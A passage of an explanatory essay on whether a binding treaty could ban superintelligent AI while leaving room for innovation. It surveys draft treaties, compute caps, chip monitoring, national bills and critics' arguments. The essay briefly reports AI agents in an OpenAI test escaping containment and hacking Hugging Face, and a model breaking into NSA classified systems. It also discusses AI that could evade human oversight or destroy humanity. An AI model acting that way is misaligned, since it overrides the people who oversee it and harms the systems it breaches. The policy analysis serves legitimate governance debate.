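# Whether a binding treaty can restrict superintelligent AI and still leave room for innovation

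## What a superintelligence treaty is, and what room for innovation means

A superintelligence treaty is a proposed international agreement under which states would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI that is substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. No such treaty exists, and no government has enacted a domestic ban. Supporters mostly fear that people could not control such a system and that it might kill everyone. Many of them also want to keep other AI, from medical imaging to coding assistants. Opponents doubt that a binding limit can stop superintelligence without also restricting these other kinds of AI.

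A few groups have written treaty text. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) draws on principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published draft articles with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Under their text (the MIRI draft), the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people keep using today's AI.

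### Definitions of superintelligence

The usual definition calls a machine superintelligent if it beats people at more or less everything the mind does. Treaty and bill drafters tend to define superintelligence by what it could do to people instead. In the articles of the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues count an AI as superintelligent if it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". A bill now before the UK parliament, quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the human authorities in charge. ControlAI, the non-profit that drew up the UK bill, also wrote a *Campaign Statement* for Canada, which describes systems that can escape human oversight, compromise national security on their own and upend international stability.

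These definitions do not cover the same systems. A model that outperforms every living mathematician, chemist and lawyer, but that its operators can reliably switch off, comes close to superintelligence on the usual definition and arguably falls outside the British one. A system that is mediocre at most things but extraordinarily good at breaking into government computers might meet the British definition but not the usual one. A definition based on harm could therefore, in principle, leave a lot of very capable and useful AI unrestricted.

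The definition is hard to apply because somebody would have to judge what a model could do to a country before anyone had built it, and Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can confidently predict this. They would have preferred to limit AI by its abilities, but without a way to do that, they limit things an inspector can measure, chiefly the amount of computation used in training. They also presume that anyone who breaks those limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. For an ordinary developer, this presumption matters more than the definition, because a company that trained a translation model with no thought of superintelligence would still break the treaty if the training run was too big.

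The restrictions also begin well short of superintelligence. Many researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at roughly human level across all cognitive domains, to come first. AGI that could do AI research might quickly build something far more capable, a process called recursive self-improvement, and Scher and colleagues want the halt to take effect before such systems exist. The UK bill would also monitor and curtail "precursors". A treaty against superintelligence therefore mostly restricts AI that is not superintelligent, and the argument about innovation is largely about how far below superintelligence the restrictions should start.

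### Training, inference and chips

The AI models behind chatbots consist mainly of parameters, numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. During training, software processes enormous amounts of data and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve the model's outputs. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question put to a chatbot, and does not change the parameters. Developers usually also do post-training, a further round of training after the main run, for instance to adapt a model to a particular task.

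The standard measure of a training run's size is the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues use as an example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", after NVIDIA's H100 chip, which can perform at most about 989 trillion FLOP a second in a standard number format. This matters to a treaty because the number of chips limits how quickly a model can be trained. At full speed, one H100 would need nearly 130 years to train DeepSeek-R1, while a thousand would need about 47 days. At half speed, which is more realistic, a thousand would need around three months. A thousand H100s cost roughly $30 million at 2025 prices.

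A state cannot see an algorithm, but it has a fair chance of finding thousands of expensive chips, because they use a lot of power and come from a concentrated supply chain, with most production in Taiwan. Scher and colleagues propose that governments combine sales records and mandatory reporting with power monitoring, inspections, intelligence work and tips from whistleblowers. Being able to find the chips makes it practical to set a compute threshold, a number of floating-point operations (FLOP) above which a developer must report a training run, get approval for it or not start it.

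The same chips do training and inference, so an inspector who has found a data centre still has to find out what it is being used for. Inspectors can detect a developer by its large number of chips only as long as a dangerous model needs that many. Algorithmic progress, the improvement of methods so that the same ability takes fewer FLOP, steadily lowers the number needed.

### What makes a treaty binding

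A treaty is binding if it creates legal obligations between the states that join it. A declaration, a pledge or a set of principles can have political influence, but a government that ignores one breaks no law. States usually join a treaty by signing and then ratifying it, and it enters into force once enough of them have ratified. A state that doesn't join has no obligations under the treaty. This is a serious gap if one superintelligence anywhere threatens everyone, so the MIRI draft also includes export controls on AI chips and other measures aimed at non-members.

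Companies do most of the world's advanced AI development, but they do not join treaties, so a treaty's obligations reach them through national law. Under the MIRI draft, each state promises not to carry out prohibited training itself and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so. To keep that promise, the state needs a statute with penalties and someone to enforce them. Bills now in circulation show what such a statute might look like. According to Out-Law, the UK bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment and would require the government to seek a global ban. An American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would set prison terms of up to 20 years, comparable to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns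 ramp up* (2026).

The same treaty could leave companies more room to innovate in one country than in another, depending on how each legislature writes the offence. A legislature can keep closely to the treaty's wording, or write an offence so broad that cautious lawyers advise against anything close to what the treaty bans.

States have already signed a binding treaty on AI that does not restrict superintelligence. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The signatories include the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan, but not China. The convention enters into force three months after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. Parties take on duties concerning transparency, accountability,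 non-discrimination and risk assessment, and must give people ways to challenge AI decisions that affect them. National security and defence are outside its scope. It does not cap the size of training runs or the capabilities of models, so a state could meet all its duties while a company in its territory worked openly toward superintelligence.

### Four meanings of "room for innovation"

People who argue over whether a treaty would leave room for innovation often have different activities in mind. There are at least four.

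The most modest kind of innovation is using models that already exist, such as asking a chatbot for help or setting an agent to work on a company's software. A treaty aimed at training can leave this use, called inference, largely alone. But Scher and colleagues point out that once somebody has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control inference as well. Leaving inference unrestricted is therefore less safe the later a treaty starts.

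Building applications is a wider freedom. It covers products that sit on top of a general-purpose model (one model that can do many kinds of task) and application-specific AI, built for a single job such as driving a car or reading scans. The MIRI draft allows exemptions for activities its general rule would forbid, and lists self-driving vehicles and medical technology as candidates. But building an application can involve training a model. A hospital that adapts a general-purpose model to its own patient records is building an application. If it does so by changing the model's parameters, it is also doing post-training, which the draft limits separately. If it only writes better instructions for the model, it isn't training anything.

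Innovation also includes training new general-purpose models, the main business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A superintelligence treaty is bound to restrict some of this training. The MIRI draft forbids the largest runs, requires approval for medium-sized ones and leaves small ones unrestricted.

The remaining kind of innovation is basic research, which includes new model designs, new training methods, and new ideas about how learning works. It may need few chips and produce no product for years. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that advances toward superintelligence or that would make the treaty harder to verify. They hope the restriction would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that within AI it may have to be "somewhat broad".

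A treaty can protect some of these activities and close off others. The MIRI draft leaves the first two fairly free and tightly restricts the other two. The opposite pattern is also possible. The protocol on blinding laser weapons, which Scher and colleagues discuss as a precedent, forbids states to use or transfer the weapons but does not ban testing them. So a claim that a treaty "preserves" or "kills" innovation means little unless it names the activity. ControlAI's statement for its UK campaign, as quoted in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* (2025), praises "specialised AIs" that advance science and medicine. That is a promise about applications, and it offers nothing to a start-up that wants to train a better general-purpose model.

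The four are also not independent. If applications improve mainly because the general-purpose models underneath them improve, a treaty that stops those models from improving will slow the applications too, however many exemptions it contains.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be ..." and strong public support. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 65,000 people had signed by early November 2025, according to the Privacy and Access Council of Canada's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). The text is very short and does not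 specify what would legally count as superintelligence or who would check compliance.

ControlAI has taken the idea to legislators. In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel describes a coalition of over 125 parliamentarians who regard superintelligence as a security threat and support binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Sobel introduced the UK bill on 8 September 2026. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to pursue an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government declined to back the bill. Bills of this type rarely become law without government support. In Canada, more than 30 MPs and senators from several parties have backed a parallel campaign,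 according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. They want their government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime, meaning a prohibition with verification, so that states can check that others comply.

In September 2026, leaders of the AI companies themselves also called for restraint. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay in favour of "pacing the frontier", or deliberately slowing improvements in the best models. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview from the Council on Foreign Relations. That summer, AI agents in an OpenAI test had broken out of their contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Martin sees the companies as stuck in a prisoner's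 dilemma in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage. A treaty could supply that assurance. The executives asked for a slower pace, and a treaty that slows general-purpose training leaves much more room for innovation than one that stops it.

The subject reached the United Nations later that month. Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue briefed the Security Council and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), the head of the Future of Life Institute, described these events, welcomed the mood and complained about the lack of practical measures. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI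 guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two countries held talks on AI that month, even though President Trump publicly rejects international controls.

The most concrete plan on a government's table is the UK's proposed Manchester Compact. Burnham set out its four principles on 30 November, and the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published them:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
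- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham hopes G20 members will sign the Compact at a summit in November 2027, ABC News reports in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The announcement does not specify the Compact's legal force, but G20 leaders normally issue political declarations, so a non-binding text looks more likely than a treaty. None of the principles forbids superintelligence by name. If interpreted strictly, the first principle would rule out any system that people could not stop, which is close to what the ban's supporters want. A looser interpretation would add some testing and paperwork but leave all four kinds of innovation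 open.

The Compact may also delay binding rules in Britain. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the country wants international agreement before it legislates on AI. Two days later, *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), from the Greek news site Enikos, summarised Politico's reporting on the obstacles: American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

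## The case that a treaty can protect useful AI

The supporters' argument that a treaty can spare useful AI goes roughly like this:

1. The danger comes from a small part of AI development.
2. That part needs rare chips and large data centres, so governments can find it and stop it.
3. Most of the benefits people get from AI today come from models and applications outside that part.
4. A narrow prohibition can therefore stop the dangerous part and leave the rest alone.

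Supporters of this argument assume that superintelligence is dangerous. Even if they are right, each step of the argument is open to question, and they concede some of the difficulties.

### The dangerous part of AI development

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives the most careful account of which AI is dangerous. It is based on three properties: autonomy (how far a system acts on its own), generality (how many kinds of task it can handle) and intelligence (how well it does them). Aguirre defines AGI as AI that has all three at or above the level of the most capable humans, and superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond that. He would forbid the combination because it could replace people wholesale and because he thinks nobody could control it.

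Systems with only one of the properties worry him much less. He gives three examples in *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human on what to build instead. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but weak, and does little on its own. AlphaGo is capable enough to beat the world's best Go players, but it plays only that game. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and he would allow them with a lot of care.

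Very few models are trained with anywhere near a dangerous amount of compute. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 above 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit they propose. Hugging Face had 8 million users in April 2025, and almost none of them will ever train a model that large.

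But these few dozen models include the ones behind the leading chatbots, and a great many applications run on them. The dangerous part of AI development therefore involves few models and developers but a much larger share of what people use. Aaron Scher, the MIRI draft's lead author, acknowledges a related problem in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). Nuclear energy and nuclear weapons are fairly easy to tell apart, but with AI, Scher says, being more powerful "directly correlates with being more dangerous". So a treaty most needs to stop the next versions of the most useful general-purpose models.

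Nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous, either. Scher compares AI development to driving toward a cliff in fog, where the sensible thing is to brake early. The earlier in development a treaty's limits apply, the more harmless AI they cover.

### Chips and data centres

Andrea Miotti, the founder and chief executive of ControlAI, bases his case mainly on hardware in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. He points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips. NVIDIA designs most of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print them. The data centres that house the chips use as much power as small cities and are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United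 Arab Emirates from 2024 to 2025.

In his talk, Scher estimates that one H100 chip draws about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much as a medium-sized or large town. He guesses that only about three factories make the main processors for AI chips. If he is right, inspectors could track new chips by monitoring shipments from those factories.

A treaty that controls rare hardware can protect useful AI because it can leave almost everyone without that hardware unregulated. The MIRI draft would require monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. Laptops, phones and gaming computers fall far below the threshold. Factories could also keep making phone chips with little disruption, since AI chips are easy to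 recognise by their large, fast memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. Scher and colleagues would let companies keep ownership of their data centres, though owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger monitored facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

This is a good argument that governments could enforce a prohibition, but a weaker one that the prohibition would affect only dangerous projects. A company that uses its chips only to answer customers' questions would still have inspectors on site.

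The hardware argument also gets weaker over time. Miotti thinks algorithmic progress and more efficient chips could make superintelligence impossible to monitor within a few years, and concludes that governments should hurry. But his forecast makes it hard to believe that monitoring only large data centres would be enough for decades, which is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well.

### Benefits without superintelligence

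In a chapter of Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that if nobody built AGI, "we may lose surprisingly little" of AI's promise. He wants to keep what he calls "Tool AI", meaning systems that stay under meaningful human control.

One argument is that people have barely started to use the models they have, which seems right. If all training stopped tomorrow, companies and hospitals would probably spend years finding uses for existing models, and most people would count those uses as innovation.

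He also notes that some of the most capable systems are quite narrow. AI that recognises speech, generates images or makes scientific predictions can be superhuman at its task while using far less computation than a treaty would need to forbid. He thinks human experts can supply the general intelligence. The world already has nuclear physicists, he argues, so they can improve nuclear physics with good tools and without an artificial physicist.

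His most ambitious idea is to combine several limited AI models with ordinary software in ways people can follow. No single component would be close to AGI, though the whole might be very general and very capable. This kind of tool is harder to distinguish from what he wants to forbid, because its safety would depend almost entirely on human oversight.

Aguirre sees this and asks for two protections. People should stay at the centre of important decisions, and any part that acts on its own should come with a guarantee that includes a figure for how likely it is to fail and a reason to believe that figure. Ideally, developers would prove mathematically that the system has properties such as a human always being able to switch it off. He says that in early 2025 engineers could produce such proofs only for quite short programs and simple properties. The narrow tools already exist, but the powerful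 combined ones depend on safety research that was at an early stage when he wrote.

Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases will take longer without AGI, which he calls "a real cost". He accepts it because a delay, unlike a catastrophe, can be reversed. If AGI has some enormous benefit that tools can't provide, people can still have it later, when somebody knows how to build AGI safely. He adds that new medicines would be of little use in a society that AI had helped to destroy. This argument is persuasive for humanity as a whole but less so for patients who will die before the delayed cures arrive, and Aguirre does not estimate how many there would be.

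### Certainty, timing and access to chips

Some supporters go further and argue that companies and governments would gain from a treaty even apart from the lower risk of extinction.

A clear limit could help companies plan and help investors judge them. Aguirre would use liability law to provide that clarity. Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if no one proved negligence. Developers of weaker, more controllable systems would get a safe harbour that protects them from this liability. Investors could then tell in advance that a medical tool was less risky than a general-purpose autonomous agent.

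Events in 2026 lend this some support. In April, as Miotti recounts, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. The company then released a scaled-back version, Fable 5, and the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had to disable both. Investors could hardly have planned for that. But a superintelligence treaty might not have prevented it, since governments would still have export-control powers and worries about hacking.

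The MIRI draft also offers less certainty than the phrase "clear rules" suggests. In an urgent case, the head of its technical body could change the training limits immediately, and the change would stand for thirty days before the United States and China had to approve it. Inspectors from either country could stop a medium-sized training run from starting. A company that only uses existing models could easily tolerate this uncertainty, but a start-up that trains its own would have to tell investors that either government might block its main project.

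The better argument is that an early treaty could be less restrictive than a late one. In a September article in Time magazine, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". After a catastrophe, governments would probably write harsher rules in a hurry. Delay could bring harsher rules even without a catastrophe, because once some model was dangerous merely to run, a treaty would also have to control inference. Scher and colleagues add that chips will have spread further by then, so inspectors would have more places to search.

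This is a reason to have some rules early, though not necessarily a halt, and it may not hold for much longer. In August 2025 Scher said that a treaty could leave people free to run models because, to his knowledge, nobody had trained a dangerous one. Less than a year later, Miotti reported that the head of the US National Security Agency had confirmed that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Mythos is not a superintelligence, and breaking into computers is far less serious than destroying humanity. Still, a treaty that took effect in 2027 or 2028 might need to restrict the use of some existing models, and using existing models is the activity supporters are most confident they can protect.

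The other promised gain is access to AI chips for states that join. Under the MIRI draft, only members could own large clusters of these chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, while the technical body would normally refuse sales to outsiders. Scher and colleagues describe the right to make and own chips as a positive incentive to join, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers its members peaceful nuclear technology. This could matter a lot to a country with no chip industry, because membership would secure the hardware its hospitals and companies need to run AI.

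A reluctant government might see the offer as more like a threat, since the reward is chips that members would otherwise withhold. The offer also does little for the United States and China, the two countries whose consent matters most. The United States already has all the chips it wants, China is building its own supply chain, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Both countries would have to join mainly because they feared superintelligence.

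### How the supporters differ

Scher and colleagues at MIRI are the most open about the drawbacks, writing that their agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities" and imposes costs on industry and financial markets. They also warn that inspections could leak sensitive information and that governments could abuse the new powers, although they think the current race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They concede that a pause of perhaps five years, rather than decades, could reduce the danger substantially. But nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, so they want an agreement that can last and that leaders can end early.

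They justify all this by the size of the risk. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more than regulators would tolerate from a nuclear plant. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The trade-off depends heavily on that probability. Somebody who put it at one in a hundred thousand could accept every other step in the argument and still reject decades without better general-purpose models.

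Scher and colleagues accept some extra danger to keep AI useful. They considered destroying existing chips and shutting the factories that make them. A state that wanted to cheat might then have needed a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to intervene. They chose monitoring instead because they want people to keep running existing models. Under their draft, a cheating state would already have the chips, and other states might have little time to react.

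MIRI describes a gradual path to the agreement, which it does not expect governments to adopt all at once. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Later they would notify each other of major training runs, and only after that would they negotiate limits. The early stages would leave all four kinds of innovation open.

Miotti writes as a campaigner and focuses on the danger and on enforcement. He argues that no country has an interest in anyone building a technology that could overpower its own security forces. If he is right, a ban on superintelligence itself would deprive countries of nothing worth having. But the argument doesn't extend to the very capable systems just below superintelligence, which many countries do want, and the Persuasion article does not discuss exemptions for them. ControlAI says elsewhere that "many AI systems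 are benign" and asks for a "surgical" AI bill. Those phrases are reassuring, but a developer couldn't tell from them which systems the bill would restrict.

RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* has a similar gap, as it does not say which AI work Britain should keep. In this 2026 commentary for the London defence think tank, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, calls for Britain to prohibit superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition for a global ban. He appeals to Britain's ambition to have "AI sovereignty", arguing that no country is sovereign over AI it cannot control.

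Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü once led the organisation that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), they argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now govern AI. Those two examples suggest quite different amounts of freedom for AI. The nuclear treaty forbids most countries a whole class of weapon, while international health rules mostly require governments to prepare for outbreaks and report them, and don't restrict medical research.

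Speaking earlier for The Elders, a group of former leaders, Robinson called for "binding, globally agreed regulations" in place of voluntary agreements after the AI summit in Seoul. The Elders had already said that AI can help address humanity's challenges if countries cooperate and take precautions. That statement supports useful applications, but binding regulations could either license or forbid the training of new general-purpose models.

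Aguirre thinks governments can start immediately with domestic oversight and liability rules and build toward international agreements. Keep The Future Human proposes that the United States fund an Apollo-style programme for controllable AI instead of a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The programme would include security features built into chips, software that engineers can prove secure, and a national effort to use AI in science. Of the supporters discussed here, Aguirre says the most about what AI developers should work on after a ban.

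### What the two detailed proposals leave open

Only MIRI and Aguirre describe limits in enough detail to test against the four kinds of innovation. Both would keep existing models in use and encourage new applications, but would not let companies keep building more capable general-purpose models.

| Activity | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Using existing models | Lawful, but large clusters need monitoring | Lawful, within a cap on the computation used to run them |
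| Building applications | Encouraged, with possible exemptions for large specialised training runs | Encouraged, with lighter rules for narrow and controllable systems |
| Training new general-purpose models | Small runs free, medium runs need approval, the largest forbidden | Lawful up to roughly human level if people can control them |
| Basic research | Restricted if it advances general capabilities or weakens verification | No direct ban among his four main measures |

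Neither plan fully protects existing models. The MIRI draft lets the United States and China cap annual production of AI chips, with room for replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". If demand for chatbots and agents grew faster than that, prices would rise or users would have to wait. Aguirre's cap on the computation used to run models is meant to stop AI from operating too quickly, but it could also slow a harmless service that needs a lot of computation.

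Applications do better, although developers who rely on freely downloadable models have reason to worry about Aguirre's plan. Users can remove the safety features from such models, so he wants strong restrictions on which powerful systems companies may release publicly. A small company that builds on open models because they are cheap and easy to adapt might have to buy access to a large company's model instead. Overall, though, Aguirre thinks start-ups would probably have more room, because once the race for size was over, companies would compete to make smaller models better and more specialised. In the closing chapter of Keep The Future Human, he says the limits would still allow "an enormous AI and AI hardware industry".

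The two plans differ most over new general-purpose models. Under the MIRI draft, companies could train much smaller models or specialised ones, but they could not lawfully train a successor to today's leading models unless the technical body granted an exemption. Aguirre's plan appears more generous because it permits general systems at about human level. However, he wrote in March 2025 that Tool AI was probably manageable "at least as long as" it stayed comparable to the most advanced systems of the day, and leading models have improved a great deal since. Keeping the 2025 standard would rule out products that people already use, while raising it with each new model would mean it no longer limited anything. Aguirre would have to choose a fixed level, and companies at the frontier would have to stop there.

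## The case that any binding limit would stifle progress

The proposals by Aguirre and by Scher and colleagues would leave existing models mostly alone but stop companies from building ever more capable general-purpose ones. Opponents doubt that the restrictions would stay that narrow, and some think even the narrow version gives up too much. Their arguments concern definitions, unforeseen benefits, slow treaties, market power, surveillance and cheating. Someone could accept some of these arguments and reject others, for example by trusting inspectors to catch every cheat but still expecting a treaty to shield today's biggest companies from competition.

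### Who opposes what

Most of the critics accept some AI law. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes a ban on superintelligence that would last until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it. He argued against one in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate on Liron Shapira's programme. But he supports SB 53, a California law that makes large AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, according to a summary of an interview with him by the podcast host Robert Wiblin. He had opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill.

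Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, prefers continuous communication among countries, developers and professional bodies to a global regulator (*Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, 2023). According to R Street's summary of the study, he grants that treaties can help against some malicious uses of AI, as they did with nuclear and chemical weapons. He has since taken a firmer line on limits to AI itself. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) welcomes talks between countries but calls it "foolish" for the United States to accept formally binding constraints on its AI industry.

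The American government's position matters most, because a treaty without the United States would leave out many of the leading developers. At the United Nations in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, he also called existential risk an "ideological fixation". He repeated the rejection in New Delhi (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In the same speech he backed a national framework to protect children and workers, and regulation of particular uses and sectors, so the administration accepts some binding law on AI at home while refusing global governance.

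President Trump's position has been less clear. In mid-September 2026, he acknowledged a need for some regulation but gave no specifics, and he blamed unidentified "negative forces" for the warnings about AI, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Later that month, he announced an accord under which AI companies would police themselves, with internal and external reviews, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

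In November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI has "bad elements" that need careful management, but that his government would not let anyone "control and stifle" it. Reports of the speech differ on one word. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) and Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which draws on White House press pool reports, quote him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "any form of globalist regulation". Opposing "robust" regulation would also rule out strong American laws, whereas opposing only "globalist" regulation might still allow a strict domestic law. Under either wording, his current policy leaves no room for a superintelligence treaty.

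In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, shares many of the opponents' worries but is not one of them. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would restrain AI quite a lot, but he has doubts about what real governments would do, especially when they have to act together.

### A ban would spread to ordinary AI

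A law needs a test that a court can apply, and nobody has a good one for superintelligence. People don't even use the word consistently. Trump, for example, uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

Ball made this kind of argument against the Statement on Superintelligence. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz recounts that Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly, and said that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". A workable version would have to specify who may train what, on which machines, and the penalties for violations. Those rules might cover some signatories' own work.

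A limit on computation already restricts some ordinary AI, and algorithmic progress could force governments to tighten it every year. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²³ within three and a half years to keep out models of the same ability. A project well under the limit at the start could be illegal by the end without having changed. Governments could slow the tightening by restricting research into better methods, but that would further restrict ordinary AI.

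Rules can also keep out products they don't forbid. McBride and Thierer say many AI companies have refused to release models to European consumers because of the EU's digital regulations.

Supporters answer that the target is clear, even if its exact boundaries are not. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, stresses that the statement is about AI that can out-think people in every strategic domain, including persuasion, hacking and politics. A system that is brilliant only at maths and coding would not qualify. A numerical limit also needs no definition of superintelligence, much as a speed limit needs no definition of reckless driving.

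Setting the limit in FLOP also avoids another objection, at least for a while. McBride and Thierer ask who decides what counts as "safe" or "fair", and doubt that countries with different values could agree. American and Chinese inspectors could count FLOP without agreeing about free speech. But somebody eventually has to decide when to lift the ban, and counting FLOP cannot establish the scientific consensus that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for. Drafters can therefore start a ban without an agreed definition, but they need one to end it, and a ban that nobody knows how to end could easily become permanent.

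### Nobody can exempt a discovery in advance

An exemption for medical AI protects the kinds of medical AI people can already imagine, but general research often produces benefits in other areas.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has made the best-known version of this argument. In a 2023 Financial Times interview described by Gizmodo, he compared regulating AI then to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. He used jet engines as an example again in June 2026, when he responded to Miotti's call for a treaty. The comparison is partly about safety, since engineers learned to make jets safe by building and flying them. It also applies to benefits, because an official who banned powerful aircraft engines in 1925 might have thought to exempt mail planes but probably would not have foreseen package holidays.

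Google researchers introduced the transformer, a design for neural networks, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation between languages. Today's chatbots run on transformers, and the same ideas helped DeepMind predict the shapes of proteins. A regulator who limited AI research in 2017 and exempted only medical work would have blocked a design that turned out to be very useful to medicine. Undiscovered benefits are also hard to lobby for, so requests for exemptions would tend to come from established industries.

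Kratsios also warns against repeating with AI what happened to nuclear power, which he describes as a foundation for abundance that the world left unrealised for decades. But the nuclear treaty promised its members peaceful nuclear technology, so his example may be better evidence about public fear than about treaties.

The jet comparison works less well for a disaster that people cannot recover from. Engineers learned from crashes because they killed only the people on board, so others could investigate. Supporters of a treaty fear an AI accident that would leave no one to investigate it. Carlsmith argues that anyone who thinks humanity might have to restrain AI to survive, and opposes restraint anyway, is saying that in those cases "our plan is to die". He accepts that an opponent can escape this by denying that such cases are realistic. LeCun's argument is strong if humanity can survive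 AI's failures, but it is not much help otherwise.

Opponents also disagree about how urgently the world needs new models. Kratsios calls adoption "the critical bottleneck" in AI's potential to transform industries. That supports Aguirre's point that people have made little use of the models they have. It also makes the argument from unforeseen benefits fairly weak against a short pause, though the argument is much stronger against a halt lasting decades, because discoveries build on one another and people would lose the later ones too.

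### A treaty would freeze early guesses

According to Wiblin, Ball puts the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%. But he thinks most current proposals for governing it are premature and that heavy-handed rules could lock in poor outcomes. He would rather wait until the problem is clearer, and meanwhile rely on layers of technical defence and on private governance.

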